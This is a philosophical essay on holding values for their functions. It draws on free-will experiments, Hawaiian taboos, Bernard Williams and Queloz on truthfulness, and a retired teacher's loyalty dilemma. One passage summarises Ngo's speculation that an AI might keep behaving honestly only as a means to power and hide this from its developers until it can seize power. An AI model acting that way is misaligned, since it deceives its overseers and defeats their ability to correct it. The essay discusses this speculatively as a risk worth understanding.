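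Even if the effect is real, it would be hard to detect. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, the correlation between belief in free will and cheating was −0.53. If the true correlation were that strong, weakening belief by 0.29 standard deviations would increase cheating by about 0.15 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.53). An experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the original had 30 people in total.

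A failed replication that measured a different outcome supports the same conclusion. In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, Eben and colleagues (2020) used Crick's text to reduce belief in free will by 0.20 to 0.33 standard deviations, about as much as in the original study. But participants who read the text slowed down after mistakes just as much as those who hadn't.

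Many of these experiments used a questionnaire that also asks about dualism, the belief that the mind or soul is separate from the body. Genschow and colleagues found that the arguments against free will also weakened belief in dualism, by 0.29. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* reports that dualists are more helpful. This is a correlation, and dualists may be more helpful because many of them go to church.

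These experiments don't show something else taking over a lost belief's role, or a habit persisting after its reason has gone. The participants' belief in free will dipped only slightly, and the dip was already smaller by the end of the session. The experiments are good evidence that reading an article against free will won't turn people into cheats, but they are little evidence of what happens when someone gives up a belief she has lived by for forty years.

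### The Hawaiian taboos

The woman at least knows what her fear of hell did for her. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes people who no longer knew what their rule did for them. When Captain Cook's sailors reached Polynesia in the 1770s, they were surprised that the islanders were relaxed about sex but strictly forbade men and women to eat together. The sailors asked why and were told that it was taboo, but when they asked what "taboo" meant, they learned very little more.

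MacIntyre, drawing on the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, suggests that the islanders didn't fully understand the word "taboo" themselves. Such rules begin as part of a wider set of beliefs that makes sense of them. If people forget those beliefs and keep the rules, the rules look arbitrary and nobody can defend them against a critic. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, and MacIntyre is struck by how easily the king did it and how little followed. He thinks that modern words such as "right" and "obligatory" may also have lost the beliefs that once made sense of them.

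The abolition may have been easy for other reasons. Kaʻahumanu, the old king's widow, shared power with the new king and pressed for the change, and high-ranking women like her had much to gain from it. Some people did resist, including the king's cousin Kekuaokalani, who led a revolt and died in battle that December. The sailors barely spoke the language and may also have had trouble understanding the answers they got.

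If MacIntyre is right, though, functional recovery would have stopped at its first step in Hawaii, listing what the eating rule did, because the beliefs behind the rule and people's reasons for keeping it had been lost. An observer could still have watched what changed when men and women began to eat together, and might have found an effect worth keeping, but only after the rule had gone.

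## What is lost when values are held for their functions

If MacIntyre is right, the Hawaiians kept a rule after they had forgotten what it was for. Someone can also make the opposite mistake, by working out what a value is for and then caring only about that. The woman who lost her faith could easily do this. She has learned that concern for her soul kept her honest, and that her honesty let her brother and her colleagues rely on her. She could go on caring about honesty itself, or she could decide that she really wants people to work well together, and tell the truth only when that helps.

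Tracing values back to reproductive fitness failed because it led to something almost nobody wants. But the woman does want people to work well together, so it is harder to see what she would lose.

### Honesty for the sake of cooperation

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) defended the value of truth against people who think we could do without it, such as Richard Rorty. He meant the value of wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others, not the value of truth itself, which is only a property of sentences. His argument starts from an imaginary small society that has a language but no writing and little technology. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

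1. People need information about the dangers and opportunities around them, and nobody can be everywhere at once.
2. They therefore have to pool what they know.
3. The pool is useful only if people take care to get things right and then say what they believe.
4. Saying what one believes mostly benefits the listener, so someone who is truthful only when it benefits him will often take from the pool and put nothing reliable in.
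5. The practice therefore lasts only if enough people think truthfulness worth having for its own sake.

Some invented numbers illustrate the last step. Suppose a farmer who lends his plough gains 2 if the borrower returns it as promised and loses 10 if she doesn't. If she keeps her word with probability $p$, lending is worth $2p - 10(1-p)$ to him, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose also that a borrower who cares about keeping her word returns the plough 95% of the time, while one who keeps her word only when breaking it would leave her worse off returns it 70% of the time. The farmer would lend only to the first borrower.

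The lender usually can't tell the two kinds of borrower apart, so he has to go by the average. If a fraction $s$ of borrowers care about their word, the average is $0.95s + 0.7(1-s) = 0.7 + 0.25s$, which is above 5/6 only when $s$ is greater than 8/15, or about 53%. If fewer do, he stops lending to anybody and the whole village loses the benefit of honesty, since, as Queloz puts it, truthfulness can survive only so many deceivers.

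The woman isn't selfish, and she would lie only when she thought a lie would help people work together. That wouldn't reassure the farmer much, because he would have to trust her judgement about what helps the village as well as her word, and she might decide that his plough would do more good with a poorer family. If everyone who shares her concern for cooperation followed her example, there would be less cooperation. But one person doing so causes little harm, which makes the change easy to justify.

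### Practices that work only if people don't do them for their function

Queloz calls this *self-effacing functionality*. A practice has it when four things are true:

- The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of the people who take part.
- They take part for reasons that don't depend on its being useful on a particular occasion.
- If they took part only when it was useful, the practice would be unstable or would stop working.
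- People have these other reasons partly because the practice would fail without them.

Liking sweet fruit doesn't fit the self-effacing pattern. Fruit is good for people, and they eat it because they like it, but if they stopped liking it they could still eat it for their health. According to Queloz, the philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks the pattern is common in ethics and gives promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law as examples.

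When a value has this structure, people who stop holding it and care only about its function need something else to serve that function. Queloz accepts that if a society systematically rewarded truthfulness with material benefits, the rewards could in principle do what valuing truthfulness does now. The farmer could ask for a deposit, for instance. But a deposit doesn't help someone who hears a shout that there are wolves on the hill and has to decide at once whether to believe it.

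### One thought too many

Holding a value for its function sometimes seems to lose something even when it leads to the right action. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. On some moral theories, the man should be moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would be moved just by the thought that it was her.

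The same is true if the extra thought is about functions. Suppose the man believes that marriage exists to give people somebody who will come to their aid, and he saves his wife because he wants that institution to thrive. She is just as safe, and he might reliably do the same again. But she wanted him to love her, and she now knows that he came for the sake of marriage and would have come for any other wife he had.

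Williams's example is most persuasive about the moment of the rescue. If the man asks himself a week later whether he was fair to the other person, his wife has much less to complain about, since the thought no longer competes with his concern for her.

### Knowing the function

The woman can't forget what she has learned about honesty, so it matters whether knowing a value's function is enough to undermine it. Williams had himself criticised *indirect utilitarianism*, which holds that only well-being ultimately matters but that people do better if they treat honesty as good in itself. Such a utilitarian would tell the woman to treat honesty as good in itself at work and remember at home that it is only a means to well-being. Williams thought that nobody could keep these two attitudes apart for long.

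The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that Williams's own account was a thinly disguised form of utilitarianism, and that showing what a virtue does can give it only instrumental value. Queloz answers that Williams can accept two claims that don't conflict:

- Honesty is valuable for its own sake.
- It is useful that people value honesty for its own sake.

The indirect utilitarian instead combines the first claim with a claim that contradicts it, that honesty is *only* useful. On Williams's view, people's attitude is useful, but their reason for telling the truth is still honesty. The woman can therefore understand exactly why societies need honest people without making that her reason for being honest.

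She does need some other way to make sense of honesty. Williams thought that something is good in itself if people need, or nearly need, to treat it that way for basic human purposes, and if they can do so coherently. Coherence requires that they can connect it with their emotions and with other things they value, so seeing the advantages of valuing it is not enough. The ancient Greeks understood truthfulness through honour and shame, and later societies connected it with freedom from manipulation and with equality. The woman used to connect honesty with her soul, and she could now connect it with her respect for her brother, or with how she felt when someone lied to her.

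The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) says that difficult questions remain about calling truthfulness an intrinsic value when Williams explains it only by what it accomplishes. These questions matter more for his project than for the woman's, because he wanted to show that truthfulness is good in itself, while she only needs to keep valuing it.

### One principle for everything

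If the woman replaced honesty with the function it serves, she could do the same with her other values. She could then replace those functions with the functions they serve, and she might go through three rounds of this.

| Stage | What she would choose by |
|---|---|
| At the start | Honesty, promises, loyalty to friends, visits to her brother, gratitude to her parents, careful work |
| After one round | Being reliable, and looking after people close to her |
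| After two rounds | Other people's welfare |
| After three rounds | Good outcomes |

At the second stage, being reliable could still be a reason for her to keep a promise that did nobody much good. At the third, an afternoon with her brother is worth no more than an afternoon with a stranger who would enjoy it equally. By the last stage she has almost no basis for choosing, because she can't aim at "good outcomes" until she decides which outcomes are good, and she has already given up the values she would have used to decide.

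The process can also end in something precise. In his essay *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky describes people who believe they have found one simple principle from which all other values follow, and who want to build it into a superintelligent AI. One of his examples is the principle of maximising complexity. When he asks about a mother's love for her child, a defender of the principle says the AI would notice how complex such relationships are and encourage them. Yudkowsky replies that an AI maximising complexity would look for something more complex than a mother and child, and replace them if it found one.

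He also offers a test for which of two values someone really holds. If people recommend complexity because they think it will lead mothers to love their children, they value the love. Someone who truly valued complexity would have to say that a mother's love is good only because it is complex, and would matter less if it became simpler. Hardly anyone would say this. The woman could apply the same test to cooperation. If she would be dismayed by a village where well-chosen lies kept everyone working together smoothly, she values honesty for more than its effect on cooperation.

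Yudkowsky thinks people have many separate desires, so he warns that leaving out even one could be disastrous. He imagines a superintelligence that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives. He therefore thinks nobody should expect to fit human morality into a simple rule, any more than a large computer file into 10 bits.

In a useful correction to the essay, one reader recommended trying to compress one's morality into as few explicit values as possible, then looking closely at where the short version disagrees with the full one. The reader found that the full version was often, though not always, the one that needed changing. This seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument because the reader kept both versions and compared them, whereas the woman's three rounds would leave her with nothing to compare.

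### Recasting narrow values as broad ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has described how agents might go through such rounds without planning to. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines the process as an agent learning to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as scientists revised their beliefs to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo thinks agents have to balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

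Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He worries that advanced AI systems might change similarly. An AI that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as ways of gaining power over the world. If it also valued honesty, it might keep behaving honestly for some time, but only as a means to power. Its developers would find this hard to detect, because its behaviour need not change until it had a chance to seize power. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative. He also thinks that AIs may systematise their values less than people do, and that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food.

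A reader asked why any agent would do this. An agent that values X, Y and Z might find a simpler value W that covers them all. It could use W as a shortcut for quick decisions and check from time to time that it was still getting X, Y and Z. Similarly, an agent that cared only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, but the economy would remain a means. On this view, people who come to care about the shortcut itself have lost track of why they adopted it.

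Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect picture of the world could keep the shortcut as a means. But he argued that X, Y and Z are usually not well defined. Someone who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide when they conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle these questions, so an agent that wants clear answers has a reason to adopt it. The reader replied that people do make these choices, which suggests that they already weigh one value against the other. Ngo thought the weights would then be vague instead.

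Both have a point, and their dispute resembles the choice someone faces in an ontological crisis. As the reader said, people have no reason to replace a value that is clear and conflicts with nothing. But when a value's object turns out not to exist, the value no longer clearly guides choices, so the pressure to recast it is strong. The woman has a good reason to rethink her concern for her soul. Her loyalty to her friends was never confused, so she has no such reason to rethink it, and doing so for the sake of tidiness would be a mistake.

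### How loyalty can turn into betrayal

Suppose the retired teacher has two old friends, Ruth and Martin. He has always been loyal to both without thinking about it, but one winter they both fall ill and he can't look after them both. His loyalty to both doesn't settle whom to help. He asks himself what his loyalty is for, and decides that it makes his friends' lives better. He then reasons that there is nothing special about these two lives, so he must really care about people's welfare. On that view, he should help whichever friend would benefit more. The view also fits everything he has done for them over the years, since all of it was good for them.

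In the spring a magazine offers him money for the story of a love affair that Ruth and Martin had long ago and told him about in confidence. Publishing it would humiliate them, which he counts as a loss of 10 each. The fee would heat the homes of thirty poor pensioners next winter, a gain of 1 each. The net gain is $30 - 20 = 10$, so by his new value he should sell the story.

He might object that his friends' welfare should count for more than a stranger's. If he multiplies it by $k$, the sale is worth $30 - 20k$, and he refuses whenever $k$ is greater than 1.5. But the extra weight only raises the fee for which he would betray them. With $k = 5$, he would still sell if the fee were enough to help 101 pensioners. He could also count the damage to his friendships, but this gives him as much reason to hide his part in the sale as to refuse it.

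If he had used welfare only to decide whom to visit, as Ngo's reader recommended, he would have kept his loyalty and refused the magazine. For months he would have behaved the same either way, and neither he nor his friends would have known the difference.

Functional recovery was supposed to preserve what the teacher valued. If he would have been horrified by the sale of the story before he began his reasoning, the recovery has failed. A utilitarian could say that he should sell the story, and that his loyalty was a prejudice in favour of two people, but that is a view about what he ought to value.

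### When looking at functions helps

People need not avoid asking what their values do. If Martin were driving a school bus drunk, the teacher might be tempted to keep quiet out of loyalty, and thinking about welfare would be a good way to correct that. The teacher can do this without reducing loyalty to welfare, because he can care about both and let the children's safety outweigh his loyalty in this case.

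Understanding a value's function can also strengthen a person's commitment to it. The woman might suspect that her honesty was never more than fear of hell. Williams's argument gives her a reason to think otherwise, because any human society would need people to be truthful, whatever they believed about the soul. Queloz adds that such an argument won't convert someone strongly inclined to deceive, who can agree that society needs honest people and leave honesty to others. But the argument can restore the confidence of someone who already cares about honesty and has begun to doubt it.

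Other values look worse when people learn how they work. Once the accountant's nieces see that their shame at disobeying their uncle helps him control them, they have less reason to accept it. The farmer and his borrowers, by contrast, can all learn that honesty makes lending possible and still be honest. So it helps to ask whether a value would survive if everyone who held it knew what it did. Williams thought that ethical practices should be able to withstand such openness, though he doubted that all of ours could. The test is imperfect, because the uncle would happily keep valuing honour after learning its function, so the answers of the people the value burdens matter most.

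Functions can also help someone decide which details of a practice to keep. The woman grew up believing it was a sin to praise a present she disliked. If everybody understands that people say such things out of politeness, the praise misleads nobody about anything important, and she can relax the rule without becoming less trustworthy.

Someone who keeps a value for its function should be careful, because the function rarely accounts for everything worth keeping in the value. People in Williams's imaginary society need to know where the wolves are, but they have no similar need for accurate accounts of the distant past. Queloz points out that the basic need for information gives no reason to prefer true history to myth. He and Williams find that reason in liberal societies' need to remember past atrocities. Someone who kept only as much truthfulness as the basic function required would therefore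 have no objection to a comforting legend about her own country.

### Keeping what the search finds

These examples suggest that the agent can guard against this loss by using functions as evidence about what she wants to keep, then holding whatever she decides to keep as a final value. What the woman learned about her concern for her soul gives her a reason to put honesty on her list. If she would want honesty even if it led to nothing further, as the baker wants the taste of cake, she keeps honesty itself rather than replacing it with trust or cooperation, which it also serves.

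Queloz, in *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*, distinguishes three uses of a story like Williams's. Such a story can help people spot what a practice might do, serve as an argument that the practice really does this, or explain why the practice has lasted. Each use requires more evidence than the one before. For her purpose, the woman needs only a suggestion of what her honesty might do, not a complete theory of where honesty came from. She can check the suggestion against her own life.

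Someone who holds honesty as a final value can still let other values outweigh it. If a violent man asks her where his wife is hiding, she can lie because she also cares about the wife's safety. She will probably feel uneasy about lying in less extreme cases, and the unease is useful, because someone who thought of honesty as a tool would lie without feeling it.

The agent also has to be able to change her mind, or the safeguard would protect the accountant's contempt for other families as well as the woman's honesty. If she reconsiders her honesty only when a lie would be convenient, she will behave much like the borrower who returns the plough 70% of the time. She can instead reconsider it when nothing is at stake, or when somebody tells her that her honesty has hurt them.

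It is harder to say what the woman should do if she has already lost the value. She can decide to tell the truth from tomorrow, but she can't decide to care about honesty. She may have to start by keeping her word for the sake of her brother's trust, and hope that honesty comes to matter to her in itself, as his company may have done.
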